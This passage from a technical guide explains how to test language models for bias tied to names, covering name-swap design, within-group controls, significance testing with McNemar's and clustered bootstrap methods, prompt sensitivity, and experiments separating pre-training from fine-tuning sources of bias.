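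When the text named Nichelle, for example, the model chose 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent", a success rate of about 3.4% for that word. Each name's profile consists of its success rates for 736 words.

The researchers then tested whether these profiles could be used to tell which of two subgroups a name belonged to. They averaged three profiles from each subgroup and assigned every name to the subgroup with the closer average. This method was right nearly every time for almost every pair of subgroups, compared with about half the time if the model treated both subgroups alike. It perfectly separated one-token Black female names from one-token White female names, so race mattered even when gender and token count were the same. It also separated names of the same race and gender that had different numbers of tokens. One exception was that male and female profiles were indistinguishable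 for one-token Asian names. The trend was weaker in RoBERTa and GPT-2.

This is good evidence that BERT responded both to token count and to something associated with race and gender. It does not show which groups fared worse, because profiles can differ without either being more harmful. Name frequency may also explain part of the token-count effect, since one-token names were more common in the pre-training text. This is less of a concern when comparing two-token names with three-token names, which had similar frequencies.

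Matching names on token count helps to explain a gap, but a gap found with unmatched names can still do harm. If a system rejects more Black applicants because their names split into more tokens, they are still losing jobs because of their names. An and Rudinger make the same point and conclude that a remedy has to address both causes. A tester who wants to measure the total effect on people should use names as they occur in the population, and one who wants to find the cause should match them. Tokenisers differ, so the matching has to be redone for each model.

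### Objections to names as proxies

Gautam and colleagues object more broadly to using names as stand-ins for social groups. Nobody can tell from a name how a person identifies, or know how often such guesses are wrong without asking the people themselves. They cite a study of tools that guess gender or race from names, with overall error rates from 4.6% to 86%. The tools misclassified 55% to 75% of people who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African, compared with less than 10% of those who identified as White, Chinese or Korean. Leaving out ambiguous names does not solve the problem, because it changes who is in the sample.

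Their ethical objections follow from these errors. Guessing gender from names often misgenders transgender people and excludes non-binary people. Applying American racial categories elsewhere imposes distinctions that may make no sense there. Publishing the guesses can also expose members of persecuted groups to surveillance.

Much of this concerns research that labels real people, which Gautam and colleagues consider unacceptable when the only evidence is a name. They accept studies of what a model associates with a name, such as whether it connects Marius with "he". They consider it only marginally acceptable to draw conclusions about gender bias in general from tests with invented people, because such tests reinforce the idea that names define people. Most name swaps fall into this middle category, but a tester can make them more acceptable by drawing conclusions only about names.

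Choosing names carefully partly answers the objections about validity. Using many names for each group prevents one famous bearer or unusual spelling from deciding the result, and matching names on frequency and token count ensures that neither can explain a difference between groups.

Testers can also ask people which group they associate with each name. Gaddis reviewed 89 studies that sent out applications with racially distinctive names and found that fewer than one in five had done this. The answers can change the list considerably. Weinberger recounts that Bertrand and Mullainathan dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African American names, because people in their survey did not perceive them that way. The Equity Evaluation Corpus, however, includes Jerome among its African American names. A model may also associate a name with a different group than people do, so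 it is worth asking the model too, as Ladhak and colleagues did with citizenship.

Even a carefully chosen list of names covers only part of a group. Of the Black children born in New York State between 1994 and 2012, only 18.9% had a first name that was more common among the children of Black mothers than among those of White mothers. A test with the names DaQuan and Jamal is therefore weak evidence about how a model treats a Black applicant called Joshua. No choice of male and female names can show how the model treats non-binary people.

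### The within-group control

A model may react to any change of name, even between two names from the same group. To measure this, the tester also swaps names within each group. Keita and colleagues instead repeated an identical input, which measures only chance variation in the output.

Barriere and Cifuentes's results show why this control matters. They ran their altered tweets through widely used classifiers and counted the tweets in each category. The table gives the percentage change from the counts for the original tweets.

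| Country of inserted names | Negative sentiment | Hate speech | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +5.4 | +23.5 | +2.7 |
| United States | +5.0 | +22.0 | +4.0 |
| India | +7.9 | +10.0 | +8.7 |
| Morocco | +4.2 | +2.0 | +60.3 |

Most of the rise in negative sentiment for Indian names also occurred with British names, so only the remaining 2.5 points could reflect a difference between the two. The Indian result alone would have suggested a substantial bias against Indian names. Barriere and Cifuentes think that the insertions made the tweets slightly unnatural, which pushed all the results in a negative direction. The rise in anger for Moroccan names is far too large to be explained this way. British and American names are only an approximate control, because the researchers did not sort the original names by nationality.

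Prabhakaran and colleagues swapped the names of different controversial public figures into each comment and found that its highest and lowest toxicity scores differed by more than 0.10 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores for ordinary names probably vary less, but a difference of 0.05 between one Black name and one White name would still be very weak evidence of racial bias.

With a model f that gives text x a score, the comparison is between two averages:

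within-group difference = average of |f(x with name a) − f(x with name a′)|, where a and a′ are from the same group

cross-group difference = average of |f(x with name a) − f(x with name b)|, where a and b are from different groups

If the model responds to names but not to the groups, the average score difference between names from the same group should be about the same as the average difference between names from different groups. A larger cross-group average suggests that the group, or something that goes with it, matters. These averages ignore the direction of each difference, so the tester also has to check which group received the higher scores.

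### Can race or gender be changed alone?

Some philosophers and legal scholars think the whole method rests on a mistake. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that an experimenter cannot change a person's race while holding everything else fixed, because race exists through a history of slavery, segregation and unequal opportunity, and it affects what the other facts about a person mean to others.

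*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) uses a résumé that lists Howard University, a historically Black institution, to show why it is difficult to change an applicant's race and hold everything else fixed. If the race changes from Black to White, the university's name stays the same but its social meaning changes. Something similar happens inside most current language models. The values computed for each word depend on the words before it, so changing the applicant's name also changes the values for the words that follow.

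The objection affects matching in practice. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) considers studies of whether prosecutors treat Black and White suspects differently. Researchers often try to remove the influence of social class. But if assumptions about class are part of what people perceive when they perceive race, this removes some of the effect the researchers set out to measure. Removing it may still be right if the question is whether people of equal standing receive equal treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't reject such tests, but they want researchers to say which differences they consider unfair, because statistics can't settle that.

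Weinberger defends the method with a more modest claim, that a name swap changes a signal of race rather than race itself. He compares it to testing whether authenticity affects the price of a painting. An experimenter can't turn a forgery into an original, but can describe an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The test is informative because such descriptions are usually reliable outside the experiment. Names must likewise be reliable signals of race in ordinary life, so the argument depends on the checks on human perception.

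Mossé and colleagues reply that race can be a cause in the way that a broad colour category can. If a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object, it does so both because the object is crimson and because it is red. The broader explanation holds because every shade of red has the same effect. They apply this reasoning to race and the features that make it up, and allow for approximate cases, in which the average effect is close to almost all the individual effects. By this standard, testers can make a claim about Black names if nearly all the Black names in a test shift the score by a similar amount, but not if two of the names account for the whole average.

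The objection applies to concluding that a model responded to race, not to the finding that it responded to a name. A tester who draws that conclusion has to defend the choice of names and of what to match.

### A worked example

Suppose that a company wants to know whether a model rates job applicants differently when their names suggest that they are Black or White. The tester writes this short biography and asks for a rating from 1 to 10:

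"Jamal Taylor grew up in Ohio and studied chemistry. He has tested drinking water for the city for six years and now leads a team of four. Colleagues describe Jamal as careful."

The first name occurs twice and has to change in both places. All the names are male, so "he" can stay. Taylor is a common surname among both Black and White Americans, and nothing else in the text points strongly to either group.

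The tester takes six names from Gaddis's list. Black mothers chose DaQuan, Jabari and Jamal most often, and White mothers chose Connor, Dustin and Ethan most often. Using each name in one text gives six texts, or fifteen pairs to compare.

| Type of swap | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Cross-group (9) | DaQuan–Connor, DaQuan–Dustin, DaQuan–Ethan, Jabari–Connor, Jabari–Dustin, Jabari–Ethan, Jamal–Connor, Jamal–Dustin, Jamal–Ethan |
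| Within-group, Black names (3) | DaQuan–Jabari, DaQuan–Jamal, Jabari–Jamal |
| Within-group, White names (3) | Connor–Dustin, Connor–Ethan, Dustin–Ethan |

Zachary is also on the list of White names, but it can't replace Jamal here because the applicant would become Zachary Taylor, the twelfth president of the United States, and the model might react to the president. The tester can leave Zachary out, as here, or choose a different surname for all the texts.

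The names DaQuan and Jabari signal race about equally, but the mothers who choose them differ greatly in education. If the model rates Jabari well above DaQuan and about level with the White names, class is a more likely explanation than race alone. Before drawing that conclusion, the tester would have to check how often each name occurs and how the model's tokeniser splits it.

Three names per group are enough to show the procedure, but a real test would need far more names and many biographies. The number of pairs then grows quickly, but each text appears in several pairs, so fifteen pairs provide less evidence than fifteen independent comparisons would.

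## Scoring the differences and deciding whether they are real

After running the pairs through the model, the tester has to turn the outputs into a measure of bias. Some measures can't show which group did worse, and others can't show how many individual results changed. The tester also has to rule out chance as the explanation for any difference.

### Models that give a score

Prabhakaran and colleagues defined several measures for models that score a text. Let f(x) be the score of the original comment and f(xₙ) its score after the name n replaces a pronoun.

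score sensitivity of name n = average over comments of [ f(xₙ) − f(x) ]

score deviation = average over comments of the standard deviation of f(xₙ) across names

score range = average over comments of [ highest f(xₙ) − lowest f(xₙ) ]

Score sensitivity measures how much a name raises or lowers the score on average, so rises in some comments can cancel falls in others. On Reddit comments, some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average and others lowered it by almost 0.02. The measure also includes the effect of replacing a pronoun with any name at all, so comparing names with each other is safer than interpreting one name's value alone.

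Score deviation and score range show how much the choice of name matters, but not which names do worse. The average difference of more than 0.10 in toxicity scores, mentioned in the previous section, is a score range. For a sentiment model, the score range was between 0.36 and 0.42, depending on the set of comments. The sentiment scale, which runs from −1 to 1, is twice as wide as the toxicity scale, but that accounts for only part of the difference. The score range also tends to grow with the number of names, because each extra name could produce an extreme score.

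A change in score matters most when it crosses the threshold for action, such as removing a comment. Prabhakaran and colleagues measured this with

label distance = average over names of [ 1 − |A ∩ Aₙ| / |A ∪ Aₙ| ]

where A is the set of original comments above the threshold and Aₙ is the set above it after the name n has gone in. The value is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they share nothing. It ranged from about 0.10 to 0.40, depending on the threshold. The researchers take this to mean that roughly 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic could change label, which is probably too high. If ten comments are above the threshold before the change, ten are above it afterwards and eight are in both sets, only two of the original ten have lost the label. But the distance is 1 − 8/12 = 0.33, because it also counts the two that gained it.

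Garg and colleagues used the counterfactual fairness gap, which for a text x is

gap(x) = average over perturbed copies x′ of | f(x) − f(x′) |

They averaged this over short comments that human raters had judged harmless and got 0.140 for their original toxicity classifier. The formula uses absolute values, so rises and falls can't cancel, but the result doesn't show which group received the higher scores. It also covers only the identity terms on the tester's list. When the researchers replaced every listed term with the same placeholder, the gap fell to exactly zero. For terms not on the list, it was 0.090, almost the same as the original classifier's 0.091. The gap also doesn't measure accuracy, since a classifier that gives both copies the same wrong score has a gap of zero.

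A model can also show a small gap because it gives nearly every input the same rating. In *Seeing Is Locating*, GPT-6 Luna's bias score was near zero because its ratings clustered tightly around 5.0.

### Decisions and generated text

For yes-or-no decisions, let n be the number of pairs, b the number in which only group A's applicant gets a yes, and c the number in which only group B's does.

gap in favourable decisions = (b − c) / n

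flip rate = (b + c) / n

The gap shows which group gains overall, but it misses flips that cancel. The flip rate counts every discordant pair and ignores direction.

For generated text, the tester can define an error in advance and subtract one group's error rate from the other's. Ladhak and colleagues' hallucination rate is one example, but it misses omissions and other errors.

Relative changes need particular care because they can make a small absolute difference look large. Barriere and Cifuentes found a 23.5% rise in hate-speech labels for British names, while the number of tweets labelled as not hateful fell by only 0.2%. This implies that the classifier had labelled roughly 1% of the original tweets as hateful, so the rise was about 0.2 percentage points.

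### Directional bias and instability

Suppose swapping names changes 100 decisions, 50 in favour of each group. The gap between the groups is zero, even though 100 pairs of applications that differed only in the name received different answers. A directional bias consistently favours one group, whereas instability means that outputs tend to change in no consistent direction when an irrelevant detail changes, or even when the input stays the same.

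Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, show how a test of averages can miss instability. They had models summarise invented résumés under names from eight race and gender groups, ending each summary with a sentence on how well the applicant suited the job. Two of these models, Gemma and GPT-4o-mini, then scored the applicant's fit from 1 to 10. When they scored the résumés directly, scores differed consistently between groups. When GPT-4o-mini scored only the final sentences of Gemma's summaries, there was no significant group difference. But 8.8% of name pairs had scores on opposite sides of a cut-off of 6, compared with 5.6% for the résumés.

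The names only partly explain this. The researchers also repeated each summary with the same name and a different random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name had an unusually large effect on the wording of the final sentence, changing only the seed had a similarly large effect. If the two effects were unrelated, the figure would be about 20%. Most of the large changes therefore occurred in summaries whose wording was unstable even when the name stayed the same.

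Nghiem and colleagues argue that this instability is harmful even if it favours no group, because it makes the outcome arbitrary. That seems right, but instability and directional bias need different remedies. Repeated runs or human review can help with unstable decisions, but repetition may not remove a directional bias, however many runs are made. A report should therefore give both the gap and the flip rate.

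### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester gives a model 1,000 cross-group pairs of job applications, and 60 are discordant. Group A's applicant gets the yes in 40 of these and group B's in 20. The gap is (40 − 20) / 1,000, or 2.0 percentage points, and the flip rate is 6.0%.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the split between 40 and 20. If the model favours neither group, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, so we would expect about 30 each. The usual formula subtracts 1 as a continuity correction, because the counts are whole numbers:

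χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 19² / 60 ≈ 6.0

This gives a p-value of about 0.014, which means a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.4% of the time if the model favoured neither group. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points, so there is fairly good evidence of a gap, but its size is uncertain.

The tester then runs 1,000 within-group pairs as a control, and 50 are discordant. The flip rate is 5.0% when the group stays the same and 6.0% when it changes. Most of the cross-group flips therefore reflect the general instability that any change of name produces. The difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.3).

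Flip rates alone can hide a difference between the groups because they don't show which group each flip favoured. General instability should favour group B as often as group A, but in this example twice as many discordant pairs favoured group A. The model may be responding to the group, to the class or age that the names suggest, or to one or two unusual names.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, explain why a real bias can have so little effect on the flip rate. Suppose that the model says yes to one version of an application with probability p and to the other with probability q. If the two runs are independent, the chance that they disagree is

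p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½ [ 2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q) ] + (p − q)²

The part with the factor ½ is the average rate at which the model would disagree with itself if it saw the same version twice, which Bellibatlu and colleagues call the instability floor. The name's effect adds only its square to the flip rate. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, the gap is 10 percentage points, but the flip rate is 50%, just above the floor of 49%. A flip rate no higher than the floor is therefore not evidence that a model is fair.

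### Repeating the same input

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures, you can't tell from one run per input whether a particular decision changed because of the name or by chance.

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the baseline disagreement between runs by giving a model sixteen invented medical cases ten times each, with nothing changed. On average, two runs disagreed on 8.7% of decisions. This average describes neither the decision to send a patient to intensive care, where the rate was 2.2%, nor the decision to advise caution with controlled drugs, where it was 17.9%. The prompt gave no criteria for advising caution, so an unclear question may explain some of the disagreement. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

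Published flip rates are hard to interpret without a floor of this kind. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) reports that changing demographic details altered 2.2% of decisions. That rate would be unremarkable if rerunning identical inputs changed 2.5% of the model's decisions, but notable if rerunning them changed none.

Setting the temperature to zero removed all disagreement between repeated runs in three of four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer. A model they accessed through a commercial service still gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, checked for this by running 500 cases twice at temperature zero, but it used a different service than in its main test, so the result is only an approximate baseline.

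Temperature zero also changes what the test measures. If a name moves the probability of a yes from 49% to 51%, the decision flips every time at temperature zero, but at a higher temperature the name changes very few decisions. The tester should therefore use the deployed system's settings and run each version several times. A majority vote of five runs removed 39% of the disagreement in the main model, but if the deployed system makes each decision only once, voting in the test makes it look more stable than it is.

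### Pairs that share a document or a name

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but they usually aren't. Testers put many names into each document and use each name in many documents, so one badly written biography can produce twenty discordant pairs.

The standard solution for documents is a clustered bootstrap. The tester draws whole documents at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test, and keeps all the pairs from each document drawn. The tester then recalculates the gap and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the recalculated gaps is the 95% confidence interval.

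Treating comparisons from the same case as independent can make the interval far too narrow. Bellibatlu and colleagues had 4,320 comparisons, but from only sixteen cases. Their clustered interval for the 8.7% rate runs from 5.6% to 11.7%. Treating the comparisons as independent would have given about 7.8% to 9.5%.

Suppose the 1,000 pairs in the invented example came from 50 documents, with 20 pairs each, and results within a document had a correlation of only 0.05. The variance of the gap would be 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as large. McNemar's statistic would fall from 6.0 to about 3.1, and the p-value would rise to about 0.08, which most researchers would not call significant.

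Names need the same treatment, because the tester wants a conclusion that holds beyond the names on the list. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* used a mixed-effects regression, which estimates how much results vary between individual names and profiles and widens the intervals to match. It also repeated the analysis leaving out one name at a time, which shows whether a single name accounts for the gap.

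### Many groups and many comparisons

A tester who compares many groups will find some differences by chance. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, made 1,386 comparisons in the larger of their two studies. If patients' race and sex had no effect, we would still expect about 69 of these to have p-values below 0.05.

A common remedy is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the largest rank k at which

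p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k / m

The results from rank 1 to rank k count as findings. None of the 1,386 comparisons passed. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* corrected for 36 planned comparisons, and none of those passed either. If the invented example's p-value of 0.014 had been one of 36 and all the others had been above 0.05, it would have failed too, because the limit for the first rank is 0.05 / 36, or about 0.0014. The tester should decide on the list of comparisons before running the model, since leaving out the unsuccessful ones makes the correction meaningless.

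A related problem is that the range of scores tends to widen as the number of groups grows, even when the differences are random. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, found that an earlier draft of their paper had overlooked this. They had compared the range across six groups with the difference between two identical runs, and took a ratio of about 2.4 for a substantial disparity. But the range of six random numbers is on average about 2.25 times that of two, so nearly all of the apparent disparity came from the method. The range across six groups should be compared with the range across six repeated runs.

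The spread in scores does not show whether the groups fall in a consistent order. In four of the hiring tests, the spread was no wider than chance would produce, but the groups' scores still differed systematically. Two other tests had a wide spread but no consistent order.

### How many pairs a small gap needs

If d is the share of discordant pairs and g is the gap to detect, both written as fractions, the number of independent pairs needed is approximately

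n ≈ 7.85 × d / g²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level. Detecting a gap half as large requires four times as many pairs, and more instability also increases the number needed.

| Gap to detect | Pairs needed if 6% are discordant | Pairs needed if 20% are discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | about 1,200 | about 3,900 |
| 1 percentage point | about 4,700 | about 15,700 |
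| 0.5 percentage points | about 18,800 | about 62,800 |

Clustering raises these numbers further, and adding new documents helps more than adding new names to the same documents. A very small test cannot produce a statistically significant result. With four discordant pairs, the exact form of McNemar's test, which is better for small counts, cannot give a p-value below 0.125 even if all four favour the same group.

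A non-significant result doesn't show that a model is unbiased, so the tester has to say how large a gap the data can rule out. Young and Matthews did this for two outcomes. Every difference in pain ratings was within one point on a scale from 0 to 10, which is good evidence against a large bias in the ratings. In their smaller study, however, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids.

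Another check is to add a known bias to the data and see whether the analysis finds it. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* added artificial differences to rankings of patients. It measured a difference of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller difference included zero, so the test could have missed a bias that small.

### Changing the test sentences

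The statistics so far mostly treat the wording of the test as fixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, changed the sentences as well, to see whether the verdict would hold for similar ones. They first replace up to three ordinary words in a test sentence with words that a masked language model, which fills in blanks, considers likely. Then they swap the identity term in every new sentence:

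bias = average over new sentences x of [ f(x with "actress") − f(x with "actor") ]

The new sentences don't need to mean the same as the original. Only the two members of each pair have to match.

Zhang and colleagues tested a small sentiment classifier for bias using a set of film reviews. Only two of their test sentences contained "actor", and these showed a slight bias against "actress". The 141,780 sentences they built from those two showed a bias in favour of "actress". Across all the word pairs, they built about 2.3 million sentences from 34 originals.

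The reversal is less dramatic than it sounds, because the researchers kept only sentences in which the swap changed the score by less than 0.005. They wanted to know whether the method could reveal a bias that these sentences hid, and its result agreed with the full test set. The reversal doesn't show how often ordinary tests get the direction wrong. The new sentences are also variations on two originals, so they are far from independent. The method is most useful as a check on a small test set and can't replace a varied one.

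### Changing the prompt

With prompted models, the wording of the question can also affect the result. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes, wording the question in five equivalent ways. In 17.1% of cases, a model's answer changed at least once. Some of these changes were ordinary instability, since answers can also change when the same prompt is repeated. On a subset, 10.5% of answers changed across three wordings, compared with 6.3% across three identical prompts. Each model's overall bias score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points across the five wordings.

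A prompt's wording can change the size of a measured bias without changing its direction. In *BanglaBBQ* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini's bias score in English ranged from 0.264 to 0.475 across three wordings. All the models' scores stayed positive, but the order of the models changed in Bangla. A ranking based on one prompt is therefore weaker evidence than a finding that a model is biased in a certain direction.

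The direction of a measured bias can change when the prompt reveals what is being tested. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six models prompts such as "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear [physical attribute] is", and a version that replaced "word" with "gendered pronoun". Prompts that mentioned gender or looked like a test made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. Small edits to prompts from earlier studies often changed or reversed the measured bias. Models may behave differently when a prompt resembles a test, but some change is expected anyway, because asking for a pronoun is a different question from asking for any word.

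Gao and Kreiss also found that counting a model's choices often makes bias look larger than measuring the probabilities behind them does. For example, a model that gives "he" a probability of 55% will choose it every time at temperature zero.

An apparent effect of wording can be a mistake. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points relative to White ones, but the Black names in that part of the test had appeared on weaker applications. Comparing the same applications reduced the difference to 0.01.

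A tester can vary a prompt systematically by dividing it into parts and writing several versions of each. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) combines three headers, three sets of instructions, three endings and two orders to make 54 versions of every prompt. This need not require more runs, because the same number can be spread across the versions. With 200 responses per model, Gan and colleagues' estimates were off by an average of 10.6 percentage points when all the responses came from one template, and by 1.9 points when they were spread at random over many. Their templates also varied the role and tone the model had to adopt, so the benefit would probably be smaller for simple rewordings.

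## Finding out whether the bias came from pre-training or from fine-tuning data

Once a tester has found that a fine-tuned model treats two groups differently, they can measure the bias in the pre-trained model and see whether it matches. Steed and colleagues did this for RoBERTa. The more strongly the pre-trained model linked an occupation with "she", the better the fine-tuned classifier tended to do on biographies of women in that occupation, relative to biographies of men. The correlation across 28 occupations was 0.43. In a second task, detecting toxic comments, the correlation across 50 identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim" was 0.59.

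These figures could arise even without bias transfer, because the pre-training corpus and the fine-tuning data may contain the same stereotypes. So could the correlation of about 0.8 between name probes and errors in summaries in the BART and PEGASUS example.

To separate the two sources, an experimenter has to change one stage of training and keep the other fixed.

### Changing the pre-trained model

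Steed and colleagues fine-tuned many altered versions of RoBERTa on the same data. For the occupation task they had more than 400,000 biographies. For the toxicity task they had just under 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which people had labelled as toxic or not. They measured the downstream bias against an identity term as

false-positive bias = (share of harmless comments mentioning the term that the classifier flags as toxic) / (share of all harmless comments that it flags)

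A value above 1 means that the classifier wrongly flags comments with this term more often than usual. (This definition follows the paper's description in words. The paper's equation instead counts toxic comments that the classifier misses.) To measure upstream bias, the researchers had RoBERTa fill in the blank in sentences such as "[identity] person is [blank]", and a sentiment classifier rated how negative its twenty most likely words were.

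They altered the pre-trained model in three ways. Some versions started from random weights, so they could learn only from the fine-tuning data. Others had random noise in the embedding matrix, the table of numbers that represents each token as it enters the model. The rest went through a debiasing method called SentDebias, which finds the directions v₁, v₂, … along which a model's representations differ by gender and subtracts that part from each representation h:

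ĥ = h − γ Σ ⟨h, vⱼ⟩ vⱼ

The usual setting is γ = 1. Steed and colleagues tried values as high as 50, as well as negative values, which add bias. Each version took four to six hours to fine-tune on one graphics processor, so a small team could repeat the experiment.

In the occupation task, debiasing the model or removing its pre-training barely changed the downstream bias. Without pre-training, the upstream scores had almost no correlation with the original ones (−0.08), but the downstream gaps still correlated strongly with the original gaps (0.93). The classifier favored male surgeons by about 1.3 to 1 at every strength of debiasing. Accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4% without pre-training, but the classifier was still usable.

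The toxicity results were less stable. Without pre-training, the model's pattern of bias had a correlation of 0.64 with the original downstream pattern. The typical bias shrank a little, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not. Accuracy also fell from 94.3% to 67.4%, so this compares a good classifier with a poor one.

A correlation of this kind compares the pattern of the gaps and ignores their size. If removing pre-training had halved every gap, the correlation would have been exactly 1. Steed and colleagues report that the spread of the gaps hardly changed in the occupation task, but anyone who repeats the experiment should report both the correlation and the spread. The debiasing result is also weaker evidence than it seems, and the versions with random weights are a much stronger test. Debiasing shrank the upstream bias without much changing which occupations leaned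 which way. Even at γ = 50, the upstream scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the original ones.

### Comparing occupations with the same fine-tuning data

Steed and colleagues also used a regression to look for a shared cause:

log(true-positive ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × (upstream bias) + β₂ × (share of "she" biographies) + adjustments for sentence template and model version

The true-positive ratio is the classifier's success rate on an occupation's "she" biographies divided by its rate on the "he" biographies. In effect, the regression tests whether a stronger upstream association goes with a larger downstream gap among occupations with the same share of women in the fine-tuning data.

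The upstream bias score did not relate to the true-positive ratio in the way transfer predicts. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of "she" biographies was associated with a ratio 6.5% higher. A fall of 0.3 in the upstream score, about what debiasing achieved for nurses, was associated with a ratio 0.5% higher, a tiny change in the opposite direction from the one transfer predicts. For the unmodified RoBERTa, the coefficient on upstream bias was 0.043 without the share of "she" biographies in the regression and −0.068 with it. We would expect such a change if the fine-tuning data had produced the original correlation.

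Fine-tuning seems to have replaced the model's old associations. When the researchers repeated the pronoun test on the fine-tuned model, its scores followed the share of women in the biographies and no longer detectably depended on its scores from before fine-tuning.

In the toxicity task, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of a term's mentions that were toxic was associated with a 6.3% higher false-positive rate, and a rise of one standard deviation in upstream bias with a 3.7% higher rate. Steed and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning data explain most of the correlation in both tasks, but their tables support this much better for the biographies. In the toxicity task, adding the share of toxic mentions barely changed the coefficient on upstream bias, which went from 0.569 to 0.568. It should have dropped if a stereotype common to the pre-training and fine-tuning text had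 produced the correlation. Some transfer from pre-training is therefore plausible in this task, although with a different upstream measure the coefficient fell from 0.40 to 0.29 and was no longer statistically significant.

The regression's standard errors are also probably too small, because the 140 data points for the unmodified model in the occupation task come from only 28 occupations, each with a single downstream gap. The share of women in an occupation may be a proxy for other features of the biographies, such as which hobbies or family details they mention.

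### Changing the fine-tuning data

Steed and colleagues discarded biographies of the more common gender in each occupation until there were equal numbers of men and women. If the share of women caused the downstream gaps, this should have shrunk them, but they kept almost the same pattern (a correlation of 0.94 with the original). The 6.5% figure therefore describes how occupations differ from each other, and a developer can't expect to gain that much by rebalancing.

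Steed and colleagues suggest that the wording of the biographies still carries the stereotype after rebalancing. The stereotype could instead come from the pre-trained model. A model trained only on the rebalanced biographies, without pre-training, would help to decide between these explanations, but they report none for the occupation task.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of the study with BERT and also found that rebalancing did little. They then deleted from the biographies the 75 words that BERT represents most similarly to "he" or "she", which reduced the downstream bias in every occupation. The result fits the idea that wording matters, but it doesn't show where the model learned the association, because the researchers seem to have deleted the words from the test biographies too. A classifier given fewer signs of gender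 will show less gender bias, wherever that bias came from.

The toxicity task is a better test, because Steed and colleagues removed comments that mention identity terms for models both with and without pre-training. The table gives the correlation between each version's downstream biases and those of the original classifier.

| Fine-tuning data | Pre-trained weights | Random starting weights |
|---|---|---|
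| All comments | 1 (the original) | 0.64 |
| Without toxic comments that mention the terms | 0.99 | −0.11 |
| Without any comments that mention the terms | 0.93 | 0.09 |

Either pre-training or the relevant comments alone were enough to produce much of the original pattern, which disappeared only when the model had neither. The pre-trained classifier labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, and Steed and colleagues think it had learned the word's use as an insult during pre-training. A model with random weights learned the same biases from even a small number of comments.

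When two sources can each produce a bias, removing one may change very little, even if it was contributing. The occupation gaps stayed stable under upstream changes, which is good evidence that the biographies alone can produce them, but much weaker evidence that pre-training contributed nothing. Testing that also requires removing the stereotype from the fine-tuning data, which rebalancing probably failed to do.

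### Upstream scores that fail to predict downstream bias

An earlier study had already cast doubt on the value of upstream scores. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, worked with static word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of its context. They measured upstream bias with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For each word w, it calculates

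s(w) = average similarity of w to male words − average similarity of w to female words

WEAT then averages s over one set of words, such as "career" words, subtracts the average over another set, such as "family" words, and divides by the standard deviation. A positive value means career words are closer to the male words.

They made each set of embeddings more or less biased, either by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving pairs of words closer together or further apart after training. They then held the embeddings fixed and trained systems to detect hate speech in English and Spanish, and to work out whom a pronoun refers to in English. A pronoun system is biased if, for example, it links "she" to a nurse more reliably than to a farmer.

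WEAT predicted downstream bias in only a few of these settings. For pronouns, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with downstream bias when the embeddings came from the word2vec algorithm, and none when they came from another algorithm, fastText. For some measures of English hate speech detection, the correlation was positive when the researchers adjusted the finished embeddings and negative when they changed the training text.

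These results show that WEAT is a poor guide to downstream bias, but the embeddings may still have influenced that bias. Before the researchers altered anything, the fastText system's precision (the share of flagged tweets that really were hate speech) was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women. With word2vec, it was 4 points lower. Both kinds of embeddings came from the same tweets, and both systems learned from the same task data, so the choice of embedding algorithm apparently changed the direction of the downstream bias, although some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs.

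### Biases that fine-tuning leaves in place

The clearest demonstrations that bias transfers from pre-training come from image models. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and trained a model on the altered collection. They then fine-tuned it on other collections without the squares. When they added the square to test images, the fine-tuned model misclassified more of them than a model pre-trained without the squares did. This happened even when the square appeared in only a small fraction of the pre-training pictures.

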